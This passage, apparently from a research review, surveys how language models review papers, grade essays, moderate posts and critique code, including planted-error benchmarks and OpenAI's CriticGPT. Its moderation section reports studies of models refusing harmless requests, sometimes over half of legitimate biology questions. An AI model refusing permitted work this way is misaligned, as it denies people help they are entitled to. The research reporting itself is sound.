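|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated claims | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Missing method details | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Typos and clumsy sentences | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

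The largest effect was an average change of −0.07 points, equivalent to GPT-4o taking one point off 36 of the 508 papers. Leaving out parts of the method had no measurable effect on the soundness score.

The typos didn't lower GPT-4o's scores for the science, which is evidence against a fixation on surface errors. But they didn't lower the presentation score either, the one score that typos ought to affect. GPT-4o's scores barely responded to anything, and serious flaws had hardly more effect than typos, so this result is poor evidence that it can tell small errors from large ones.

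Li and colleagues also report that GPT-4o sometimes treated missing method details as a presentation problem. A statistical test found that the presentation score fell when the details were removed, while the soundness score did not. The average fall was so small that it rounds to 0.00, which means a total loss of less than three points across all 508 papers, and it is surprising that the test detected it. The label also isn't clearly wrong, because the study's definition of presentation includes whether it is "clear what was done and why", and a paper with half its method missing doesn't meet that standard. The label might still mislead researchers, who could respond to a complaint about clarity by polishing the text when they needed to explain or repair the experiment.

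In a second experiment, GPT-4o played the meta-reviewer, who reads the paper, the other reviews and the authors' reply and then recommends a decision. Here the altered papers scored higher than the originals. When the prompt asked only for an overall score, exaggerated claims raised it by 0.34, missing methods by 0.36 and typos by 0.32. The model was probably not responding to the flaws themselves, since such different changes had nearly the same effect. GPT-4o had written all the alterations, and Li and colleagues suggest that it may prefer its own text. They also give an example in which the model noticed the typos but accepted the authors' claim to have corrected them.

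The other reviewers' verdicts mattered much more. Changing only their recommendations to "strong reject" lowered the overall score by 1.65 points.

### Planted errors that break a paper's main claim

A score can stay the same even when the written review mentions the flaw, so other researchers examine the review's text. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted faulty reasoning in nearly 150 papers, asked automatic reviewers for ordinary reviews, and checked whether the reviews of the flawed versions focused more on soundness. They found that the automatic reviewers failed to detect the errors.

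An ordinary review covers many things at once, which may make errors harder to find. In earlier work by Liu and Shah, models including GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked specifically for errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites this result and therefore asks models only for errors. The benchmark contains 713 altered versions of papers from a 2025 machine learning conference, each with one planted error that invalidates a central claim. Some papers appear in two versions.

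They built it in several steps:

1. A model, either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed the main claims of each paper.
2. For each claim, the same model rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held.
3. The model then removed errors that it judged invalid or too easy.
4. A fresh copy of the model searched the altered paper, knowing that one claim was broken. If it found the error, the researchers discarded that error too.

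In early trials, the models sometimes wrote superficial or stylistic mistakes when asked for errors, so the researchers had to specify that they wanted a core conceptual flaw. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, but only 468 remained after strict filtering and the conversion of the papers to PDF.

Five models then read the papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages, with the most significant first. To decide whether a listed passage matched the planted error, Xi and colleagues computed

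similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other) / (words in the longer passage)

and counted anything above 0.5 as a match. A language model also judged each passage, and a match by either method was enough. The combined result agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases.

| Model | Error listed first | In the first three | In the first ten | Average passages listed |
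|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

Even the best model missed about three in five of the errors. The filters removed whatever GPT-5 or Gemini could find easily, so these figures understate how well models find errors in general. They especially understate how well those two models do, since each had already failed to find the errors it wrote. GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini had written. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better, as they have in code review.

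The order of the passages matters to a human reviewer with little time. When GPT-5 found the planted error, it listed the error first only 23% of the time, compared with about 12% for a random order. A reviewer who checked only the top passage would therefore usually miss it. GPT-5 may have listed other serious problems first, since accepted papers can contain other real mistakes and Xi and colleagues did not sort the listed passages by severity.

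### The topics that model reviews dwell on

*Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Mind the Blind Spots*, compared the subjects of model reviews with those of expert reviews. The study, which is separate from Shin's radiology experiments, used 676 papers that ICLR had rejected. For each paper, the researchers took the strengths and weaknesses that the human meta-reviewer considered important, and had eight models write reviews.

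They then labeled every point by its target, such as the method, the experiments or the treatment of earlier research, and by the quality it addressed (validity, novelty, clarity or impact). For example, "the experiments lack a strong baseline" concerns the validity of the experiments, while "the notation is confusing" concerns clarity.

The models wrote mostly about technical validity, while the experts divided their attention more evenly among validity, novelty and clarity. A reviewer preoccupied with surface errors would have commented on clarity more than the experts did.

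The models' main weakness was in assessing novelty, which they often praised and rarely criticised. This is a serious omission because a correct, clearly written paper can still repeat published work. A reviewer can't tell from the paper alone that its idea is old, and has to know or look up the earlier work. Models have similar difficulty with missing security checks.

Shin and colleagues compared only the labels, so agreement between models and experts is weak evidence of good criticism. If an expert pointed out a fatal error in an experiment and the model asked for one more dataset, the two would match. Even with this lenient matching, the best model's overall F1 score was only 0.37, though two of the models scored about 0.85 on weaknesses in the experiments.

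The models also wrote about the same number of points for every paper, while the experts' counts varied. The models listed about as many strengths as weaknesses, with the Llama models averaging 3.17 strengths and 3.15 weaknesses per review. A model that produces a standard number of weaknesses may list minor ones for a good paper and omit serious ones for a bad paper, although the study did not test for this.

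### Harsh marks for grammar, near-human marks for content

Early research on essays found that models were better at judging language than content. *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) compared five models with 37 teachers, who rated 20 German school essays on ten criteria (Technical University of Munich, *AI as Essay Grader*). It concluded that models could assess surface features such as grammar and sentence structure much as people do, but lacked a deep understanding of meaning. In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024), GPT-4 graded 60 master's essays under four sets of instructions, and the instructions made little difference to its grades. The study suggests that GPT-4 was responding to general features of the essays, possibly including language and style, rather than to the criteria it was given.

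*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared scores from five open-weight models with those of human raters for each criterion, using thousands of essays. The table shows how far the scores from the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, were above or below the human scores on two collections of essays by English learners, both graded on a scale of 1 to 5. The short prompt only named the criteria, while the long one described what each score required.

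| Criterion | Difference, short prompt | Difference, long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Content | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| Cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| Organisation | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 |
| Language | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 |
| Conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) | −1.05 | −1.03 |

Kucia and colleagues think that the model grades mainly on formal correctness, while people are lenient as long as the message is clear. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the model may have graded learners by the standard of native speakers because the prompts left out the writers' age, level and first language.

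The model's harsh marks for grammar don't seem to have lowered its marks for content, which were slightly above the human ones even though the essays presumably contained many language errors. When the same model gave American school essays a single overall score, using the long prompt, it averaged only 0.05 points below the human raters on a six-point scale. The harshness would hurt students most if a school added up the separate marks. It is fairly easy to correct because it was so consistent that five to ten human-marked essays were usually enough to detect it.

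### Do small errors pull down good essays?

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six GPT and Llama models grade more than 5,000 essays. They concluded that models overrate short, thin essays and penalise small language errors in well-developed ones.

Agreement between the models and the human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was poor. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and this version counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point one. Two human raters reached 0.72 with each other on the American essays. No model exceeded 0.30 with either of them, or 0.34 with the human scores on a set of essays by English learners. Agreement depends heavily on the set-up, though. Kucia and colleagues' best model reached 0.60 on a different collection of American essays.

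The models scored weak essays higher than people did and strong essays lower. Mathew and colleagues read some of the essays where the scores differed most. The weak ones were often readable and on topic but offered little support for their claims. The strong ones often contained slips in punctuation or capitalisation, which the models flagged in their feedback. An automatic checker found at least one language error in every essay that people had given the top score.

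But the scores would look much like this even if models ignored spelling altogether. Suppose that model and human scores have the same average and spread, and a correlation of *r*. If people place an essay *d* points above the average, the model will typically place it

*r* × *d*

points above the average. With a correlation of 0.5, an essay that people put four points above average gets only two points above average from the model, and an essay four points below average gets only two below. The highest correlation in the study was 0.57, so the models were bound to mark the best essays down and the worst ones up. And because every top essay contained an error, there was always one for the feedback to mention.

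Inspecting individual essays suggests that the errors lowered the scores, but it cannot establish this. Mathew and colleagues note that existing datasets cannot settle whether people are more forgiving of small errors in well-developed essays. To test the models, researchers would have to correct the errors in strong essays and have the models grade them again.

Two perturbation studies come close to testing this, and their results appear to disagree. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a system that scores the content of written answers, not the quality of the writing. Spelling errors had no noticeable effect on the scores until more than 30% of the characters were wrong, or about two letters in every six-letter word. Simpler words and sentences made little or no difference. The study contrasts this with earlier research in which spelling errors strongly affected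 the marks people gave, so a model may be less distracted by spelling than a human marker on this kind of task.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a Llama model and a Qwen model marked essays down for informal or non-native wording, scoring them consistently lower than human graders did. In mathematics, the models gave nearly full marks to most answers, whether a student wrote "subtract 5 from both sides" or "u gotta take away 5". However, the maths scores had almost no correlation with the human ones, so the models may have treated both wordings alike only because they gave nearly everyone full marks.

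The two results are compatible, because spelling can be irrelevant to a system that scores content even if phrasing affects the mark when a model grades an essay on general impression. Many teachers also expect students to write in a suitable register, so informal wording in an essay is not quite a surface error. Neither study made the comparison in the tram example, between the penalty for spelling errors and the penalty for removing the argument from the same essay.

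### Feedback on student writing

Students can learn more from comments than from a grade if the comments address what most needs improvement. Mathew and colleagues asked the models to explain their scores, then used a language tool to sort the praise and criticism by topic. For essays by English learners, the models gave most of their praise to content and criticised language more than content or organisation. For the American essays, they spread their criticism more evenly across topics.

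A student who reads "interesting ideas, but check your verb endings" may not realise that the essay has no real argument. Still, language may have been the learners' greatest weakness, and the study had no teachers' comments for comparison. It also counted how often the models mentioned each topic, without checking whether the comments were correct or came first.

The researchers also estimated which comments went along with higher or lower scores. They trained a separate program to predict each model's score from the number of positive and negative remarks on each topic, and measured how much each count changed the prediction. Adding up their figures for one set of American essays gives these shares of the total influence:

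| Topic of the remarks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 19% | 44% | 32% |
| Organisation | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Style | 28% | 13% | 33% |
| Conventions | 25% | 15% | 13% |

Remarks about conventions influenced scores about half as much in GPT-5 mini as in GPT-3.5, and remarks about ideas influenced them more. This is some evidence that newer models give less weight to surface errors, although the influence of style did not fall in the same way. The figures relate scores to the models' own comments, which may leave out things in the essay that affected the score.

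### Polished writing with weak content

A model can also reward polish, giving a good mark to a well-written essay with a bad argument. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had people and language models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical errors.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) rewrote research ideas in different styles without changing their content, and found that style still influenced newer models' judgements. This only partly repeats the 2023 result. The 2026 benchmark did not compare factual errors with grammatical ones, so it doesn't show which a current model would penalize more.

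The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) makes the same complaint about current systems, describing them as rewarding "style over substance". In the test it describes, three leading systems, including the latest versions of Claude and ChatGPT as of April 2026, graded more than 750 psychology coursework essays from three British universities. They matched the human degree class only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst work. A smaller study found that two versions of ChatGPT gave 50 bioscience essays higher marks on average than people did, as reported in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). Kucia and colleagues' open-weight models were mostly too harsh, so no single correction would suit every model.

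Wu and Aji proposed rating accuracy, language and other qualities separately instead of giving one overall verdict, and found that this improved language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy. Li and colleagues' meta-reviewer experiment supports this approach. When GPT-4o had to score each quality of the paper separately, changing the reviewers' verdicts to "strong reject" lowered the overall score by 0.01 points, compared with 1.65 when it gave only an overall score. Separate scores also let a teacher see when an essay lost marks for spelling and decide how much spelling should count.

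## Minor violations and serious harm in content moderation

Systems that screen online posts usually score several kinds of problem separately, as Wu and Aji proposed for rating answers. A platform can still overlook a serious violation when it decides how to respond to those scores.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how the commercial services work. A platform sends a post to the service, which returns a confidence score for each category, such as hate, threats or profanity. The platform compares the scores with a threshold and may then delete the post, hold it, add a warning label or stop recommending it. Some platforms send posts that score near the threshold to a human moderator. Thresholds can differ between systems. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of several systems, used 0.5 for Google's ShieldGemma and 0.7 for Perspective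 API, an older service that is now closing.

Suppose somebody posts this under a local politician's video: "What a shitty speech. Your daughter looked cold waiting for the bus this morning." A moderation system scores the message 0.97 for profanity and 0.35 for threats, with a threshold of 0.5 for both. It flags the message for profanity and sends the user an automatic warning about language. If it had flagged the message as a threat, a human moderator would have reviewed it urgently. A benchmark that records only whether the system flagged the message would count this as a success, even though the system missed the threat.

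The scores measure confidence, not severity, so a score near 1 for swearing doesn't mean the swearing is worse than the threat. A platform could set a lower threshold for threats, say 0.3, because missing a threat does more harm than missing a swear word. Moderators would then have to read more false alarms.

Better detection may not help if the system keeps only one label. The table shows the result of each of three rules, first with the original threat score and then with a higher one.

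| Rule | Threat score 0.35 | Threat score 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Report every category above 0.5 | Profanity | Profanity and threat |
| Report only the highest score | Profanity | Profanity |
| Check profanity first and stop at the first match | Profanity | Profanity |

The system has detected the threat, which scores 0.60, but the last two rules discard it. Checking the most serious categories first would fix this flaw in the first-match rule, but not the problem of a threat that scores 0.35.

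### Explicit words and implied harm

The veiled threat scores low because none of its words is threatening. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested how earlier systems handled such differences, using 3,728 short messages in 29 groups. Perspective recognised all the direct threats against protected groups and 85% of the messages that demeaned a group by implication. SiftNinja, another commercial system, recognised 50% of hateful messages containing a slur but only 4.5% of direct threats. Both systems made few errors on harmless swearing, so they were not simply flagging every rude word.

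Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services in 2024. The table shows the results for two of them on four collections of posts.

| Collection | Kind of hate speech | Amazon missed | Perspective missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Explicit, in long comments | 8.1% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain | Explicit, in short posts | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| SBIC | Implicit, written by people | 25.1% | 55.0% |
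| ToxiGen | Implicit, mostly machine-written | 51.9% | 75.4% |

Both services missed more implicit hate than explicit hate. But the collections also differ in length, origin and labelling, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

An audit of the streaming site Twitch isolated the effect of wording more directly. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments to private channels and recorded which ones AutoMod, Twitch's automatic filter, blocked. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments overall and only 6% to 7% in two collections of implicit hate. The researchers then took 110 hateful messages without slurs that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups, and AutoMod blocked all 110.

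Chance is an unlikely explanation, because AutoMod gave the same verdicts when the researchers repeated a set of messages. The slurs did make the messages worse, so AutoMod was right to react to them, but it should also have blocked the originals, which were already hateful. When the researchers gave language models Twitch's guidelines, the models caught more hate than AutoMod did, so AutoMod's results are weak evidence about the best current models.

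*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on newer models. Models judged the same texts under separate criteria, including offensive wording and harmful intent. The table shows recall on each criterion for two of the models.

| Collection | GPT-5.2, wording | GPT-5.2, intent | Gemini 2.5 Pro, wording | Gemini 2.5 Pro, intent |
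|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 94% | 33% | 91% | 25% |
| X-Sensitive | 89% | 38% | 90% | 30% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 94% | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| Toxic-Chat | 96% | 73% | 84% | 16% |

On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 missed two thirds of the comments with harmful intent but still judged intent correctly 91% of the time, because few comments had harmful intent. It found nearly all the wording violations but judged wording correctly only 63% of the time, mostly because it also flagged mild, joking or quoted language.

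The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers defined the right answers. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, and fixed rules turned those scores into labels. A text counted as harmful in intent if it scored above 3 for both a harmful theme and approval of the harm, and if its approval score exceeded its neutrality score by more than 2. Five people checked 200 texts, and their majority verdict agreed with 84% of the intent labels. That is good agreement for a subjective question, but some of the apparent misses may still be labeling errors. The small gap on the OpenAI collection shows that models don't always struggle with intent.

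Other recent results vary just as much. In *Harm or Humor* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 85.6% on explicitly harmful jokes in Arabic and 71.9% on implicitly harmful ones, while Gemini models had only a marginal gap in English. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that, outside hate speech too, models handled explicit statements better than subtle ones.

Models do especially badly when each part of a post is harmless and only the combination causes harm. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) tested this with social media videos. On one set, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 33% of the harmful videos and GPT-5.4 caught 12.5%, while they correctly passed 96% and 100% of the harmless ones. As with the online shop's query, the model has to connect several facts to recognize the harm.

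### Harmless text with alarming words

The opposite error is to flag harmless text because it contains alarming words. In HateCheck, Perspective correctly passed only 15.6% of messages that quoted hate speech to condemn it. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found a related problem in later language models. When checking for implicit hate, they focused too much on mentions of sensitive groups, and so labeled harmless text as hateful too readily.

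Chat assistants can make this mistake when they decide whether to answer a question. *XSTest* (2023) tested them with safe requests that contained words such as "kill", and attributed many of the refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the safe requests from *XSTest*. However, they refused 6.2% to 32.8% of the requests in one newer collection of harmless requests and 15.2% to 45.2% in another. The newer collections are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't show how often models refuse ordinary questions.

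Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. On the first of the newer collections, the filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore accounted for about three quarters of the failures.

Specialist subjects can cause many more refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that three models refused more than half of a set of legitimate requests about biological research. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these harmless requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. Its refusals evidently didn't track risk closely, though the vocabulary, the topic or the type of task could be the reason.

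Slurs are a harder case because their meaning can depend on who is speaking. Chance and Chang used 300 posts containing slurs, which members of the affected communities had labelled as derogatory or reclaimed, meaning used by the community about itself with pride or affection. None of the eight current systems tested reliably matched the community's judgement. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. For some systems, though, the researchers counted any flag as a verdict that the slur was derogatory, even though the system may have flagged something else in the post.

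Reliance on vocabulary can explain both missed threats and false flags. Suppose a system flags messages with a danger score above 0.5, and it gives "How do I kill a frozen program?" a score of 0.80 and the message about the politician's daughter 0.35. It flags the harmless question and misses the threat. Changing the threshold can fix either error but not both, because the question has the higher score.

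AutoMod missed most implicit hate, but it also blocked 89.5% of harmless statements that used sensitive phrases to educate or empower, and 98.5% at the strictest setting. Twitch's own policy allows such uses. Hartmann and colleagues found signs of the same cause in the commercial services by hiding individual words and measuring how the scores changed. Words such as "gay" and "Jews" contributed to false flags, while pleasant words such as "lucky" and "brave" contributed to missed hate.

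A system that flags many harmless texts may just be strict, so a high rate of false flags doesn't by itself show that it relies on vocabulary. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran several models on the same balanced set of harmful and harmless texts. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. These models mostly made opposite errors, and a different threshold might help either of them. Changing the threshold can't fix a system that often makes both errors, as AutoMod did.

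### When one message breaks several rules

Few studies test messages that contain both a minor and a serious violation. The closest is *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models have to list every violation in a text. It has 980 harmful texts, 81% of which break more than one rule. Insults are the most common violation, with 575 examples, while drug abuse has only 34.

Dong and colleagues calculated F1 in two ways. Micro-F1 pools all violations, so insults have a large influence on it. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each category, which gives drug abuse as much weight as insults. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro-F1 of 0.79 but a macro-F1 of 0.54, so it did much worse on some of the rarer categories. The researchers conclude that models tend to flag frequent violations and overlook rarer ones in the same text, for example by reporting hate speech but not graphic violence.

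This resembles the message with the swear word and the threat, but rare violations aren't necessarily severe. In the benchmark, for example, body-shaming is rare and racism is common. A low macro-F1 can also come from false alarms, or from a few mistakes in a category with only 34 examples. The models weren't tested on the same text with the insult removed, so the results can't show displacement.

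The benchmark's construction is another reason for some caution. A language model merged shorter texts to create many of the examples, and three other models supplied most of the labels. Two of these, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, were also among the models tested, which may have raised their scores. Even so, DeepSeek's score for finding all the violations in a text fell from 0.86 to 0.63 when it reasoned before answering, so more reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee a more complete list.

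### Whether models rank severity as people do

A moderator with a long queue needs to know which posts to read first. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared people's ratings of hateful comments with those of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The researchers then fitted this model to the answers:

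log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − reluctance of the rater − threshold for answer *k*

Here *p*ₖ is the probability of choosing answer *k*, and higher values of *k* mean more hate. The equation distinguishes a rater who is reluctant to call anything hateful from one who ranks the comments differently.

The models' combined ratings put 5,990 comments in nearly the same order as people's ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.916, where 1 means an identical order. All nine models were more likely than the typical person to rate comments as hateful, but they were generally less likely than expected to label a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. In the largest disagreements, the models interpreted the questions about these severe harms more literally than people did, while applying the general label "hate speech" more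 broadly.

A literal reading is sometimes correct, since a comment can be vicious without calling for violence. But it could be a problem on a platform that escalates a message only when the model identifies a threat of violence. The model might recognise the message about the politician's daughter as hostile and still answer that it contains no threat. Sachdeva and Boudol don't test this directly, because their results rank whole comments by hatefulness, not the violations within a comment by urgency.

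Agreement is weaker when raters have to choose a severity level. *FlexGuard* (2026) used five levels, from benign to extreme, and found that a language model agreed with professional annotators on 69.9% of user prompts and 63.2% of chatbot responses. The annotators had AI assistance, which may have raised the agreement. Models also differ in how severely they rate harm. *StereoTales* (2026) compared ratings of harmful stereotypes and found that Google's Gemini and Gemma models consistently gave lower harm ratings than people did, while several OpenAI models gave ratings close to or slightly above the human ones.

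Some evidence also suggests that moderators handle severe content better than mild content. *BingoGuard* (2025) warns that existing systems may miss lower-risk responses from chatbots, and finds that training a moderator on severity levels improved its detection. As in code review, severe cases may be easier to find because many are explicit. A moderator could then catch most severe content and still miss the threat to the politician's daughter, which is serious but contains no threatening words.

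## How training data, human ratings and prompts shape what gets reported

A model's tendencies when reviewing may come from the reviews in its training data, the answers human raters preferred, or the prompt and filters developers added. Prompts are the easiest of these to test because researchers can change the prompt and run the same model again. Training a second model on different data costs far more, so there is less evidence for the explanations based on training.

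### What human code reviewers comment on

If human reviewers mostly write about small matters, a model that imitates them might do the same. The usual evidence is the estimate that about 75% of the problems reviewers raise are about maintainability. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) sorted the problems found in nine reviews at a software company and 23 reviews by students. They called a problem functional if it could make the program fail when it ran, and an evolvability defect if it only made the code harder to understand or change, or more prone to future errors. Excluding false alarms, evolvability defects made up 77% of the problems found at the company and 85% of those found by the students.

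Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, found a similar split in three samples from two projects, where 69% to 81% of changes concerned maintainability. They counted the changes programmers made to code during review, not the review comments. The two counts differ quite a bit because code authors and reviewers dropped 7% to 35% of the suggestions, and 10% to 22% of the changes were not prompted by a written comment.

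Maintainability problems can be serious. In Mäntylä and Lassenius's study, about 10% of the evolvability defects concerned visual layout, such as indentation and blank lines. At the company, 55% concerned structure, such as duplicated code or a function in the wrong place, and roughly a third concerned documentation, a category that includes names and comments and mixes trivial problems with serious ones. Layout therefore accounted for about 8% of the real problems there. In two earlier experiments that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, programmers took 28% to 36% longer to extend or repair a badly structured system than a well-structured one that did the same things.

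The developers had also tested their code before the reviews, so the tests had presumably removed many functional defects already. A model that learned to expect three maintainability problems for every bug would have the wrong expectation for untested code.

A model that learns from reviews learns which comments tend to follow which code, not just how common each kind of comment is. If human reviewers nearly always object to a query like the online shop's, the model can learn to object too, however rare such queries are. Imitation should do the most damage where reviewers said nothing, because when a reviewer misses a bug and approves the code, that review becomes an example of passing over similar code.

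These are predictions, and the available evidence doesn't fit their simplest version, in which AI reviewers just reproduce the mix of concerns found in human reviews. In the study of instruction files, surface structure made up a far larger share of the AI reviewers' concerns than of the human reviewers'. General-purpose models also learn from textbooks, bug reports and security advisories, and code review comments are probably a small part of their training data.

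In *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025), Wong, Bhandari and colleagues at Meta used a Llama model to grade human code review comments and discard those that were trivial, vague or impossible to act on. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to review code, using the remaining reviews of about 5,000 code changes. Precision fell from 11.3% to 11.1% and recall from 8.1% to 7.6%. Further training on pairs of better and worse comments raised precision to 13.5% and recall to 9.3%.

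Removing nitpicks from the examples was evidently not enough to produce a good reviewer. This doesn't show that nitpicks in training data are harmless, because Wong and colleagues did not train another copy of the model on the unfiltered comments. They also trained the model with only one pass through the examples.

The filter may also have removed some valuable comments. It rejected any comment that referred to something outside the changed code, but some serious flaws can be recognised only by looking at another file. A model trained on the remaining comments has fewer examples of reviewers connecting a change to code elsewhere.

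### Why raters can overlook an omission

Human ratings could favour small corrections even if every rater cares more about serious flaws. A rater who reads the spelling-only review of the shop's code can check both corrections in seconds, but has to find the injection to mark the review down for missing it. A rater who doesn't find it sees a short, accurate review and may give it a good score. If it gets one, training makes such reviews more likely.

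Comparing several reviews helps only if one of them mentions the flaw. Suppose a model reports the injection in 10% of its reviews, and a rater who wouldn't notice it alone compares three of them. The chance that none of the three mentions it is

0.9³ ≈ 73%

In nearly three quarters of the comparisons, the rater chooses among reviews that all have the same omission, so the choice has to depend on something else, such as tone, length or the spelling corrections.

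Human raters sometimes miss serious problems, even in answers they mark as flawless. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had an AI critic look for errors in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had marked as flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, OpenAI's contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. Part of the difference arises because the critic had picked out answers that were more likely to be wrong.

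### How OpenAI trained a critic with planted bugs

The critic in that experiment was CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to comment on errors in code. McAleese and colleagues wanted raters to reward critiques that caught serious bugs, so they made sure that the raters knew about at least one. Most of the training data came from the following procedure:

1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to insert one or more subtle bugs, and described each bug as if reporting it in a code review.
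2. The contractor checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models and one consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions.
4. The researchers trained a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a critique.
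5. They trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

In the comparison, contractors scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, and whether it included a nitpick or a problem that didn't exist. They also rated how concise it was and how good it was overall compared with the others.

McAleese and colleagues explain the separate questions with an example in which one critique correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while another makes two minor points and no mistakes. A rater who looks only for errors in the critiques would choose the second, although the first is arguably more useful.

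Planting bugs lets raters mark a critique down for what it omits, because they know what a good one should contain. The contractor's own critique also ensures that every comparison includes at least one that catches the bug, even when all three models miss it. With a planted bug, there is always a serious problem to find, whereas many ordinary answers contain none and raters can only compare how critiques handle small problems.

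In an experiment by McAleese and colleagues, raters agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug. Critics trained without code containing planted bugs did much worse, both on such bugs and on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, though GPT-4 rather than people scored the critiques for this comparison. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters had produced a worse reward model.

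The way people collect ratings can affect whether a model reports serious bugs. In the experiment by McAleese and colleagues, critic models trained without planted bugs caught fewer bugs. But McAleese and colleagues don't report that these critics wrote more about spelling, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary ratings teach a model to prefer typos.

In 2024, CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT but many more than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments produced fewer than CriticGPT alone but more than contractors working without it.

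Whoever plants the bugs partly decides which flaws the critic will report. CriticGPT did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to omit many types of error that contractors had rarely planted. The code was also short, and the critic couldn't look at other files, so the method's success may not extend to flaws like a missing check elsewhere in an application.

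CriticGPT could catch a serious bug and also overstate a lesser problem, leaving the programmer to work out which warning mattered. In one example, a function was supposed to open files only from the folder `/safedir`, but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly explained that files in a folder with a similar name could pass the check. It then warned that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities, which McAleese and colleagues give as an example of overstated severity.

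### A bonus for longer critiques

McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. They were also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented problem. To control this trade-off without retraining the critic, the researchers generated many critiques of the same code and chose the one with the highest value of

reward score + *b* × number of highlighted passages

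Each highlighted passage is a piece of the code with a comment attached, and *b* is a bonus that the researchers set. The search first forces the critic to highlight a passage and comment on it, and generates four versions. Each later round keeps the two critiques with the best reward scores and generates four new versions of each, with another forced highlight. Four rounds therefore produce 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques.

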